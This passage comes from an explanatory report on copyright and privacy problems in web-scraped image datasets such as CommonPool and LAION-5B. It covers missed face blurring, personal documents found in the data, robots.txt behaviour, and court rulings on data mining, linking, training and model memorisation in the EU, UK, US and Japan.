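In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee and colleagues looked for such signs in two random subsets of CommonPool, one of 12.8 million image-caption pairs and one of 128 million. They kept only the pairs with English captions, about half of each subset. In the larger subset, they could still download 47.7 million of the images from these pairs.

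They searched for copyright notices in the captions, in text visible in the images, and in the images' EXIF metadata, which a camera or editing program stores inside the file. They found a notice for 1.22 million images, or 2.55%. Nearly 90% of these had an entry in the metadata's copyright field, which someone looking at the picture would not see. The larger subset is a hundredth of CommonPool, so they estimated that 122 million English samples in the full dataset have copyright information. The extrapolation is reasonable because the subset is random and the share in the smaller subset was almost identical (2.56%).

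The estimate of 122 million counts only pictures whose files, captions or visible text include a notice. The number of protected pictures is far higher, because copyright does not depend on a notice. Some of the notices may permit reuse, because the researchers also searched for Creative Commons licences. The estimate also leaves out pairs with captions in other languages.

Watermarks are much more common. These are logos, names or patterns that owners place over a picture to identify it or discourage copying. Lee and colleagues examined 955 random CommonPool images by hand and found watermarks on 106. Allowing for sampling error, that means 9–13% of the dataset is watermarked, or roughly 1.2 to 1.7 billion images.

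A curator who wanted to remove watermarked images would have trouble finding them. The researchers tried four automatic detectors on the same images. The best one missed about 40% of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. LAION-5B, which overlaps substantially with CommonPool, came with a watermark score for every image, but only about a third of the images with a high score had a watermark.

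Two of the researchers also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most English samples. They found that 60% of the samples from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping. Most of these terms did not mention AI. A third of the samples came from sites that limited their content to personal, research or non-commercial use.

The 60% figure applies only to samples from the 50 domains, which supplied about 45% of CommonPool's English samples. The researchers therefore found terms prohibiting scraping for about 27% of the English samples. They did not read the terms of the many smaller sites that supplied the other 55%, so the true share of English samples could be anywhere from 27%, if none of those sites prohibits scraping, to 82%, if all of them do.

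Even for the 50 largest domains, the terms may belong to the company that stores an image rather than the website that displays it. Suppose a photographer has a personal website whose terms forbid AI training, but stores the picture files on Amazon's servers. CommonPool lists only the Amazon address, and Amazon's terms do not include the photographer's conditions. Among the samples from the 50 domains, 27% came from content delivery networks, which store copies of files so that pages load faster, and another 19% came from website hosting services. To follow the photographer's terms, a user would need the address of the page where the picture appeared, which the table does not include.

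Lee and colleagues recommend that curators publish page addresses in future. This would help owners but could also make strangers easier to identify, because the page around a picture often gives a name, an employer or a town.

### What robots.txt files show

Website owners can also use a robots.txt file to list which parts of a site each automated program may visit. In CommonPool's documentation, Gadre and colleagues answer a standard question about whether the people in the dataset consented to the collection of their data. They say that they respect robots.txt files, but acknowledge that someone may have uploaded pictures of people without consent. They thus treat a website's permission as relevant to the consent of the person photographed, which resembles the mistake of treating a photographer's open licence as the subject's consent.

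Users of CommonPool do not necessarily respect these files either. Common Crawl obeyed them when it archived the pages, but Hong and colleagues report that the program that downloads the images does not check them. By default it does obey a separate tag that sites can attach to individual images, which stopped about 51,000 downloads in their test of 12.8 million. A site that wanted to keep the program out would have to tag every image. Even then, the program requests the whole file before it obeys the tag, so the site still pays for the traffic.

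Lee and colleagues matched 1.13 million samples from the 50 largest domains to a robots.txt file that named at least one program. Nearly half came from sites that completely banned GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect web pages. More than a quarter came from sites that completely banned Common Crawl's own program. Common Crawl obeys such bans, so the researchers suspect that these sites added the ban only after they had been archived.

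Whatever their legal force, these bans do little to stop CommonPool's users from downloading images. The download program does not identify itself as GPTBot or Common Crawl, so bans that name either one do not cover it. Sites can also write a rule for all programs, but among the samples from sites with such a rule, only 3.9% came from sites that banned all programs completely.

### The people whom blurring missed

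Gadre and colleagues chose a free face detector, SCRFD, and tested it on 3,293 images. It found every face in 90.5% of the images with clearly visible faces, compared with 93.8% for Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service. Across the full dataset, even a low error rate affects many people.

To estimate how many faces went unblurred, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images from CommonPool. It detected faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD, the blurring tool, had found none. The researchers checked all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854; the others were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the full dataset would contain between 100 and 119 million images with faces that SCRFD missed entirely.

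The true number is probably higher, because the estimate omits faces that both programs missed and images in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. The curators' own test also suggests a higher number. Rekognition found faces in about 19% of the images, and if SCRFD missed at least one face in 9.5% of those, roughly 230 million images would contain a face it missed.

Most of the missed faces were small, often less than 20 pixels across, and would be hard to recognise on their own. But of the 854 images, 52 came with a name, 155 came with a location, and 48 showed a child under 13. The missed faces were also darker and younger on average than the ones SCRFD found. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be related to known biases in face detection, but caution that these measurements are rough.

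Blurring also does nothing to protect personal information in text. The researchers searched the 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool for words such as "resume" and "cover letter", and downloaded 3,634 matching images. Of these, 805 showed documents that were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of those documents, the researchers found a public profile or news article that shared at least three details, such as a job title, city and graduation year. Scaling up this count gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of real people with an online presence.

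The 168 résumés included phone numbers, email addresses and 112 physical addresses. Some also gave the person's religion, disability, criminal record or passport number, or the birth dates of their children. Hong and colleagues also found images of credit cards, driving licences and children's passports.

Lee and colleagues found most of their copyright notices in the images' EXIF metadata, and Hong and colleagues found personal details there too. The "artist" and "camera owner" fields often contained full names. Of the 5,000 images with location data that Hong and colleagues checked, 28.6% gave the exact coordinates, and about 6% of those also gave a full name. Deleting all the metadata would protect these people's privacy but would also remove the photographers' copyright notices.

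### What happens when a website deletes a picture

URL-only release gives people some protection, because later users cannot download a picture that its website has deleted. *RedCaps* accepts that, as pictures disappear, researchers will find it harder to repeat an experiment exactly.

All the images in CommonPool were available when its curators built it, but 21.4% failed to download when Hong and colleagues tried in April 2025. About a third of these failures were dead links. In another 19% of the failures, the website refused access. Some of these images still opened in an ordinary browser, which suggests that the sites were blocking scrapers. One website, which had supplied about 0.4% of the dataset, or roughly 50 million images, now requires a login.

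But the protection is incomplete. People who downloaded a picture earlier still have it, and the table keeps its caption, features and face coordinates. Other websites may also have copies. Hong and colleagues traced an image of a US social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had taken it from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the copy.

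The person shown may also have no control over the website. In 2022 a Californian artist who goes by Lapine searched LAION-5B with a recent photo of herself and found two pictures of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013. According to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), she had signed a form that allowed only her doctor to use them. He died in 2018, and she does not know how the pictures reached the web. Ars Technica also found thousands of similar patient photos in the dataset.

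When a friend of Lapine's asked how to get the pictures removed, Romain Beaumont, an engineer at LAION, referred them to the hosting website. He also suggested that people could make a list of links they wanted left out, which developers could choose to follow. LAION had a removal form for Europeans, but it applied only when an image's metadata linked it to a name. Lapine lived in California, and her name was not attached to the pictures.

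Beaumont's advice was partly right, because deletion by the website would have kept the pictures from later users of LAION-5B and from everyone else who visited the page. But a curator who hosts no pictures can still delete links, as LAION did in 2024 with links to suspected child abuse imagery. LAION could therefore have deleted Lapine's links too.

Children are even less able to find and remove their own pictures. Fortune (2024) reports that Human Rights Watch found at least 170 links in LAION-5B to photos and personal details of children in Brazil, many from family blogs and social media. The organisation said this was likely an undercount. Publishing links instead of image files did not hide these children, because the links still led to their photos and personal details.

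Gadre and colleagues go somewhat further than Beaumont did. They accept removal requests through LAION's website and offer to tell people where a sensitive picture is hosted. But people have to know they are in the dataset before they can ask, and the form requires the identifier of the row containing their picture.

### Restrictions and the claims they protect

Releasing only URLs protects photographers because the curator does not distribute copies of their work, but anyone who follows a link sees the faces unblurred. Face blurring protects the people pictured by making their faces harder to recognise, but users still have a copy of the rest of the photograph.

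The two methods also interfere with each other. A curator who publishes only links cannot supply blurred pictures, so CommonPool's table includes face coordinates for users to do the blurring themselves. But anyone who wants a collection of faces can turn the blurring off and use the coordinates to crop the faces from the pictures. Hosting blurred copies would have protected people better, but Gadre and colleagues would then have been distributing billions of images that mostly belong to someone else.

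The table compares the main kinds of access restriction by how well they protect the photographer, the person shown and the website that hosts the picture.

| Restriction | Photographer's copyright | Person shown | Website's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Weak: the curator cannot license other people's images | Weak: depends on users obeying | Weak: does not stop scraping |
| Gated access | Partial: fewer people get copies | Partial: the curator can refuse risky uses | Partial: fewer people get the site's content |
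| URL-only release | Partial: the curator shares no copies, but every user makes one | Weak: links lead to the person until the site deletes the picture | None: every user scrapes the site again |
| Face blurring | None: the rest of the picture remains | Partial: hides detected faces, but not names or documents | None |
| Features or a trained model only | Strong in most cases: outsiders get no pictures | Partial: a model may still recognise people or reproduce pictures | Partial: outsiders need not scrape the site |
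| Withdrawal | Partial: earlier copies remain | Partial: earlier copies remain | Partial: earlier users keep the links or files |
| Non-release | Strong against outsiders, but the curator keeps its copies | Strong against outsiders, but people cannot check whether they are included | Partial: only the curator scrapes the site |

Licence terms can also mislead users about what they are allowed to do. In *Suggestion*, a post on Hugging Face, the site that distributes many of these datasets, the user adamhrv complained that people take the open licence on LAION's links to cover the images too. Lee and colleagues describe a similar risk with CommonPool, whose users may assume that the curators have already dealt with owners' consent, even though the users scrape the sites themselves.

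### What a design reveals about its maker

Face blurring is fairly good evidence that a curator cares about privacy, because it takes some work and does not reduce the copyright risk or keep anything from competitors. Gadre and colleagues also give privacy as their reason for blurring faces.

But in one of their tests, blurring lowered a model's accuracy at recognising objects only slightly, from 28.7% to 28.2%. They note that it could do more harm to a model that generates faces, which their competition did not involve. Their choice therefore does not show how much accuracy they would have given up to protect the people in the pictures.

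Releasing only URLs is much weaker evidence of what a restriction protects, because curators do it for different reasons. In *Questions, answered*, LAION responds to a question about copyright by describing its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet", and explains that it discarded the photos after computing their features. RedCaps publishes links partly so that people can remove their pictures by deleting their posts.

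In explaining why CommonPool contains only links, Gadre and colleagues say that the dataset is too large to archive and that they do not distribute the raw data because of "safety considerations", although this phrase may refer to the unfiltered collection rather than to the images in general. They do not mention copyright in that explanation. In response to a separate documentation question about intellectual property restrictions imposed by others, they say only that they do not claim copyright in the samples themselves, which leaves the photographers' rights unaddressed.

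The rest of CommonPool's design does not show whether copyright was the reason for distributing links. Gadre and colleagues did not filter out pictures with copyright notices, which might suggest that they were not worried about copyright. But they would also have had no reason to filter those pictures if they thought links were enough to avoid infringement. They say that they built on the process used for LAION-5B, so they may have adopted its format without considering copyright themselves. The dataset's size and earlier practice are at least as likely as copyright to explain the links.

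A design can even suggest the opposite of what its maker intended. CommonPool's curators published face coordinates so that users could blur the faces, but someone who saw only the coordinates in the table might conclude that the curators wanted to help people collect faces.

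## How copyright law treats scraped images used for training

Whether copyright gives a curator a good reason to withhold pictures depends on what people do with them. Five acts can infringe copyright: downloading pictures to check them, publishing links to them, sharing the files, copying them again to train a model, and distributing a model that may contain copies. A court can allow one of these acts and forbid another, and different people often carry out different acts. For example, LAION downloaded pictures and published links, while the British company Stability AI used pictures from LAION's lists to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

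### Downloading pictures to check them

Kneschke's case against LAION is about this act. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a court press release republished by the picture agencies' association, describes how LAION built its dataset in the second half of 2021. LAION started with an American list of image addresses and descriptions. Its software downloaded each picture, compared it with its description and discarded the pairs that did not match well. LAION then published the addresses and descriptions of the rest. One of the pictures it downloaded was a preview of Kneschke's photograph from the stock agency's website.

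Kneschke found many of his pictures in a LAION dataset in April 2023 and asked LAION to remove them. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION replied that it "only maintains a database containing links to image files". That was true of the published dataset, but the lawsuit concerned the earlier download.

German law has two exceptions for text and data mining, both based on an EU directive from 2019. The Copyright Act defines mining as the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information, particularly about patterns, trends and correlations. Section 44b lets anyone, including companies, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. For works online, the opt-out counts only if it is machine-readable. Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy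 works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case on 27 September 2024 because section 60d covered LAION's copy. The court thought the general mining exception probably applied too, according to *German Court Says LAION Didn’t Violate Copyrights*, but did not have to decide the point.

On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal, relying on both exceptions. The judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission. But LAION's software had compared the picture with its description to check whether they matched, and the judges counted this comparison as mining, so they did not need to decide whether training a model on the dataset would also count.

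The judges also accepted LAION as a research organisation. They saw the dataset as the product of a methodical, verifiable process that could lead to new knowledge. They regarded its availability to companies as a natural result of making it available to everyone. Making the dataset public may have helped LAION, because section 60d excludes an organisation if a company has a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. A curator who shared a dataset only with a corporate sponsor could lose the exception.

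Kneschke's opt-out argument failed because of how the stock agency had written its terms. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains that the ban on automated access was written in ordinary language in the website's "Usage" section. The ban mentioned scraping, indexing and caching, but not text and data mining. The judges held that an opt-out can take any form that a machine can understand, but that Kneschke had not shown that software could understand this one in 2021. heise online's *AI Training* reports their reasoning that a program able to compare pictures with descriptions could not necessarily evaluate long terms of use. They also found that Kneschke was not legally entitled to payment.

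A court might rule differently if a curator scraped the same website today, because language models can now read such terms easily. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, wrote in a November 2026 opinion in another case that a reservation in a website's terms could be enough to opt out if current scraping programs can reliably interpret it. He also accepted robots.txt files. If the Court agrees, the many websites that ban scraping only in their terms may have stronger claims over recent datasets than over CommonPool or LAION-5B.

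The uncertainty makes it harder for curators to know which pictures they may copy. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, supports the EU's opt-out system but argues that it needs standard machine-readable signals and clear criteria for a valid opt-out.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a copy and said the question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, and that LAION's software had only compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining.

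The German statute favours LAION on this point because it refers to the analysis of "one or more" works. However, the statute has to follow the directive, whose definition Szpunar (2026) quotes in full in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. That definition covers automated techniques for "analysing text and data in digital form" and sets no minimum amount of text or data.

Koch explained that his court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice. A few days later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that a referral was likely. The German judges did not set a decision date at the hearing, but Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives it as 17 December 2026. The judges could refer questions to the Court of Justice that day instead of ending the case, so the Hamburg ruling is not yet final.

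In the United States, the closest precedents for this kind of download come from image search. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that search engines could make small copies of pictures to help people find them. LAION can make a similar argument, since it copied pictures only to build an index. But unlike a search engine, which sends potential customers to a photographer's website, a dataset mostly leads to automated downloads by scrapers.

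### Publishing links

European courts treat a link differently from a copy. In *Svensson* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a website does not need permission to link to a work that the rights holder has made freely available online. In *GS Media* (2016), which concerned links to leaked Playboy photographs, the Court held that linking to a picture posted without permission can infringe copyright if the person linking knew or should have known that the posting was unauthorised. The Court presumes that people who link for profit knew this, unless they show otherwise.

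These rulings are final, but they concerned a few links for people to click on, not billions of links for software to process. A large dataset is bound to link to some pictures that were posted without permission. A nonprofit curator who does not know which ones seems to face little risk under *GS Media*. A company that publishes the same dataset would be in a weaker position. Either could become liable by leaving a link in place after a photographer had pointed it out.

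In *Perfect 10*, the Ninth Circuit held that a website does not display a copy of a picture if the file stays on someone else's server. This "server test" helps curators in California who release only the URLs of images, though some judges in New York have rejected it. A photographer could still accuse a curator of helping users to infringe, a claim that depends on different rules and on what the curator knew and intended.

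An exception that protects the curator does not automatically protect the people who use the links. LAION could ignore opt-outs under section 60d because it was a research organisation. A company that downloads the same pictures in Germany has to rely on section 44b and respect machine-readable opt-outs.

### Sharing the image files

Reposting a picture online usually requires permission, even if it was already free to view. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a German pupil had copied a photograph from a travel website for a school presentation, which the school then put on its site. The Court of Justice held that the school needed the photographer's permission. A German ruling of 17 September 2026 takes a similar approach to social media. Albrecht (2026), in *LG Hamburg*, reports that the Hamburg Regional Court upheld a photographer's claim against someone who had pinned a photo on Pinterest.

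A curator who posts image files on a public website does much the same thing on a larger scale. The mining exceptions are of limited help because most of them allow people to copy works but not to distribute the copies. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who can copy | Can owners opt out? | Can the copies go to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 44b | Anyone with lawful access | Yes, in machine-readable form for works online | No, and users must delete copies they no longer need for mining |
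| Germany, section 60d | Non-commercial researchers, research organisations and some libraries, museums and archives | No | Only to a defined group for joint research, or to individuals who check its quality |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research | No | No, unless the owner agrees |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone who uses the work for analysis and not for enjoyment | No general opt-out | Yes, as far as the purpose requires |
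| United States, fair use | Depends on the four factors | No formal system | Depends on the four factors |

Section 60d therefore gives gated access a basis in copyright law. Suppose a German university has scraped a million photographs to study how well software recognises animals. It can share the files with a partner laboratory on the same project and let an outside expert see them to check the results. It must end this access when the research or the check is finished.

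But many datasets are shared on much looser terms than this. A curator who sends files to anyone with a university email address is probably not sharing them with a defined group for joint research, since the applicants may be strangers working on unrelated projects. To rely on section 60d, the curator would have to ask what each applicant is working on and with whom. That would also let the curator refuse uses that could harm the people in the pictures, though the rule exists to protect rights holders.

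The UK is stricter. A researcher who copies photographs under section 29A infringes copyright by giving the copies to anyone else without the owner's permission, even if the recipient also wants them for non-commercial research. A British university that refuses to share an image collection built this way may be obeying the law.

Japan has one of the most permissive laws. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets people use works in any way necessary for data analysis, provided they do not aim to enjoy the works or let others enjoy them. The exception covers companies as well as researchers, and can allow them to pass image files to another developer. It does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Government guidance gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis.

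Under American law, whether a curator may share copyrighted files depends on fair use, and the main rulings on training provide little support for sharing them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, one of the two cases from June 2025, the judge ruled that Meta could train on the authors' books, but left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed copies while downloading them through a file-sharing network. A curator who wrongly assumes that a ruling about training also covers distribution could owe heavy statutory damages if the dataset is large.

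### Copying to train a model

The EU has no final ruling on whether developers may train models on protected works, but Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 gives some guidance. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies.

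Advocate General Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles in the case, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He answered them anyway, taking the view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works without permission. According to KIberblick, developers must still have lawful access, which rules out pirate sites and bypassing technical barriers, and they must respect valid opt-outs.

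The judges do not have to follow this advice, and Szpunar warns that on hypothetical matters he sometimes offers "a provisional view only". If the judges agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they may leave those questions unanswered. The LAION case could then be their next chance to interpret the exception.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Like Company also relies on a special right for press publishers, and told the Court that it was not claiming copyright in the articles. That difference should not matter much for photographers, because the mining exception applies to both rights.

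A Munich court had taken a narrower view of the exception a year earlier. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025) held that section 44b covers copies made while preparing training data, but not those made in training the model, because training does more than prepare for mining. An appeal is pending.

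The Federal Court's summary suggests that the Hamburg judges in the LAION case did not need to decide whether both exceptions cover model training, since LAION's comparison of pictures and text was already mining. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* nevertheless lists the ruling as applying both exceptions to training. The Hamburg and Munich courts agree that section 44b can apply to preparing a dataset. Under these rulings, a German curator who only downloads and filters pictures is legally safer than a developer who trains a model on them.

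Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that the company had scraped millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped this claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The High Court therefore never decided whether training a commercial model on scraped photographs infringes British copyright. The exception in section 29A would not cover such training in the UK, since it applies only to non-commercial research.

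In the United States, judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new.
2. The nature of the work. Creative works receive more protection than factual ones.
3. The amount copied. Training an image model normally requires the whole picture.
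4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was highly transformative and a fair use. The authors who sued feared that the model would help people write competing books. Alsup replied that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. But he judged each kind of copying separately, and held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to pay roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works to settle the case.

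Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*, but for a different reason. He thought training on protected works without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing material. The 13 authors lost largely because they offered almost no evidence that this was happening to their books. Other authors with better evidence could win, even against Meta.

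In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence in February 2025, and the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in September 2026. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. The tool competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate new text, so the case is not a close match for one about an image generator.

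An appeals court's ruling carries more weight than the rulings by Alsup and Chhabria, which don't bind other judges. But the Third Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in states such as Delaware and Pennsylvania, not in California, where the best-known image cases are.

The US Copyright Office tried to give more general guidance in its report on generative AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It was more favourable to non-commercial research whose results do not reproduce the works than to commercial models that produce competing material, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. The Office also said that building a dataset from protected works involves copying in its own right, so a curator would need a defence even if nobody trained a model. Courts can consider the Office's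 view but do not have to follow it.

### Why rulings about text only partly apply to images

*Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross* all concerned text. Some of their reasoning applies equally to photographs, because an image model also learns statistical patterns from whole works, and its developer can argue that this serves a new purpose.

The effect on the market may be different for images, however. Someone who wants a particular novel is unlikely to accept a chatbot's imitation of it, but a company that needs a picture of a woman drinking coffee may be just as happy with a generated one. A stock agency could therefore find it easier than a novelist to show the kind of harm that concerned Chhabria, though the owner of an ordinary holiday snapshot would find it much harder.

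Agencies can also point to lost licence fees, because they already sell images for AI training. Whether a court counts those fees could decide an image case. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. The Copyright Office thought such losses could count if a licensing market existed or was likely to develop, and Bibas considered the potential market for training data in *Ross*.

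The Supreme Court's ruling in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) may also help photographers. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that this use had essentially the same purpose as the photograph, to illustrate an article about Prince, so the first fair-use factor favoured Goldsmith. A photographer could argue that generated images also compete with photographs as illustrations for articles. A developer would answer that the relevant use is training, which happens before anyone asks for a picture.

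Other differences favour developers. Anthropic and Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries, whereas image scrapers mostly collect pictures that anyone can see on ordinary websites. A developer who took images from behind a login or paywall would lose this advantage. Many scraped photographs are also factual records, such as pictures of a car for sale or a street after a storm, so they have weaker protection than a novel under the second fair-use factor.

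The American image cases have so far involved procedural steps more than rulings on these questions:

- *Andersen v. Stability AI*. A group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in California in 2023. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims continue. He decided only that the claims were plausible, not that training on the artists' work was illegal.
- *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty sued in Delaware in 2023, then withdrew the case and filed it again in California in August 2025. Because the company had alleged that millions of photographs were involved, this case could test fair use on a scale close to that of a large dataset.
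- *Disney and Universal v. Midjourney*. The studios sued in California in June 2025 over both training and generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. Midjourney argued that its training was fair use. Famous characters are easy to recognise in a model's output, so a victory for Disney might not help a photographer whose picture left no visible trace.

These cases are a small part of the litigation over generative AI and copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report more than one hundred pending lawsuits. Lemley has represented defendants in several of them, including *Andersen*.

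### Distributing a model that may contain copies

If a trained model contains copies of the images used to train it, anyone who distributes the model may also be distributing those copies. This matters to a curator who releases a model instead of images that are too risky to share.

After giving up its training claim in London, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" because making the model had involved copying Getty's photographs. It did not argue that the model stored them. British law forbids people to import or distribute an infringing copy in certain circumstances, even if someone else made it abroad.

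On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, so the law could apply to software. But she held that the model was not a copy, because its weights, the numbers it learned during training, neither stored nor reproduced Getty's pictures. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026, so the ruling may not be final.

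The Munich court reached the opposite result a week later in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. It held that a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes evidence that the model predicted each next piece of the memorised text with very high probability, often close to 100%. The court held that the mining exception did not cover these copies because they remained in the model and served no further analysis.

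The two rulings are less contradictory than they look. In *AI-trening*, Vislie (2026) compares them and attributes GEMA's victory to memorisation. GEMA could show that simple prompts produced the lyrics, while Getty had accepted that the weights did not store its photographs. A photographer who could get a recognisable copy of a picture from a model might therefore do better than Getty did, at least in Munich.

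Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a similarly practical approach and treat a model as containing a copy only if someone can extract the work easily. They consider this the most likely result under current law but an unsatisfying one. Under this approach, the same model could contain an illegal copy of one famous picture and no copy of millions of others.

Extraction appears to be rare for images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues chose the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from the caption of each. They recovered about 100 of the originals. Models are more likely to memorise pictures with many duplicates, so the rate for an ordinary photograph should be lower.

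Releasing a trained model instead of the photographs reduces a curator's copyright risk but may not remove it. Deleting duplicate images before training would reduce the risk further. Releasing only a few numbers computed from each image is safer if nobody can reconstruct the picture from them.

### Does the law require curators to withhold images?

Copyright law can require a curator to restrict access to scraped images, depending on where the curator is and how they obtained the pictures. A British researcher who copied photographs under section 29A cannot pass them on without the owners' permission. A German research organisation can share its files with partners on the same project but not with the public. Elsewhere in the EU, a curator who posts protected photographs online needs permission or an exception that covers publication, because the directive's mining exceptions cover only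 copying.

Releasing image files is legally risky in the United States, though not clearly forbidden. A university that shares a small set of factual photographs for research has a reasonable fair use argument, while a company that publishes millions of stock pictures has a poor one. Neither can be sure of the result until a court weighs the four fair use factors, so a cautious lawyer might advise both to withhold the files, even though a court might have allowed the university to publish them. The same university would have less reason to withhold them in Japan.

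In any country, curators can share public-domain pictures without a licence, and openly licensed ones if they follow the licence's conditions.

Copyright gives curators much less reason to withhold links. A nonprofit that published links to freely available pictures would usually have a strong legal position in Europe, although it might have to remove some after a complaint. A company faces more risk from the presumption in *GS Media*, but the presumption does not prevent it from naming the websites it used.

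## How privacy law treats scraped images of people

LAION has so far defeated Kneschke's claim in the German courts, but those rulings dealt only with the photographer's copyright. Germany's mining exceptions are based on a 2019 directive, and Article 28 of that directive requires anyone who uses personal data under it to comply with the GDPR. Keeping an image of a person can therefore breach the GDPR even if copyright law allowed the copying.

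Suppose a German research laboratory copies the stock photograph of a street with a passer-by in the foreground. Section 60d lets it do so without asking the photographer. But if the passer-by is recognisable, the laboratory is also using that person's data, so it needs one of the GDPR's six lawful grounds, which do not include a copyright exception.

The GDPR has no general exemption for information that is already public, but most US state privacy laws have one. For a dataset curator, this is the most important difference between the two systems.

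### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Under the GDPR, and the version the UK kept after Brexit, a photograph is personal data if someone could identify the person in it by means they are reasonably likely to use. With face search engines, a stranger may now be able to identify a face in a crowd that only friends could have named in 2010.

Biometric data is a narrower category with stricter rules. According to the GDPR's preamble, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that allows unique identification. Computing a code that lets software recognise the passer-by's face elsewhere makes the street scene biometric data. Storing the scene does not, and drawing a box around the face so that software can blur it probably does not either. The GDPR bans the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

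Photographs can be sensitive in other ways, for instance by showing a patient in hospital. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items, the ban covers the whole set when even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Read literally, that would cover almost any web-scale image dataset. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it does not apply to pictures posted by somebody else, such as Lapine's medical photographs.

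### What a legitimate interest must satisfy

Curators can rarely get consent from the people in billions of pictures, so they usually have to rely on another of the six grounds, called legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how this applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A developer has to pass three tests:

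1. Interest. The aim must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. It can be commercial.
2. Necessity. There must be no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. Balance. The rights and interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

Some image datasets could have trouble passing the necessity test. PASS, the dataset without people, worked about as well as ImageNet for teaching models general visual patterns, so a curator who wants pictures only for that purpose would struggle to show that faces are necessary.

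The balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB's opinion lists relevant facts, including where the data came from and whether people know their data is online. The passer-by has a good case on this point because they may not know the photograph exists. The developer can strengthen its own case with safeguards such as avoiding sensitive websites, respecting robots.txt files and letting people opt out, without giving a reason, before training begins.

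The opinion leaves regulators to judge each case, without approving or forbidding scraping in general. The ICO took a similar view in the same month. It considered legitimate interests the only legal ground then available for training generative AI on scraped personal data, and described scraping as "invisible processing" because people do not know it is happening.

In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of its adult users in the EU, and accepted that the company had a legitimate interest. But Meta had told its users about the plan and given them a form to object. Someone who scrapes images usually has no relationship with the people shown and no way to warn them.

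### How far research is excused

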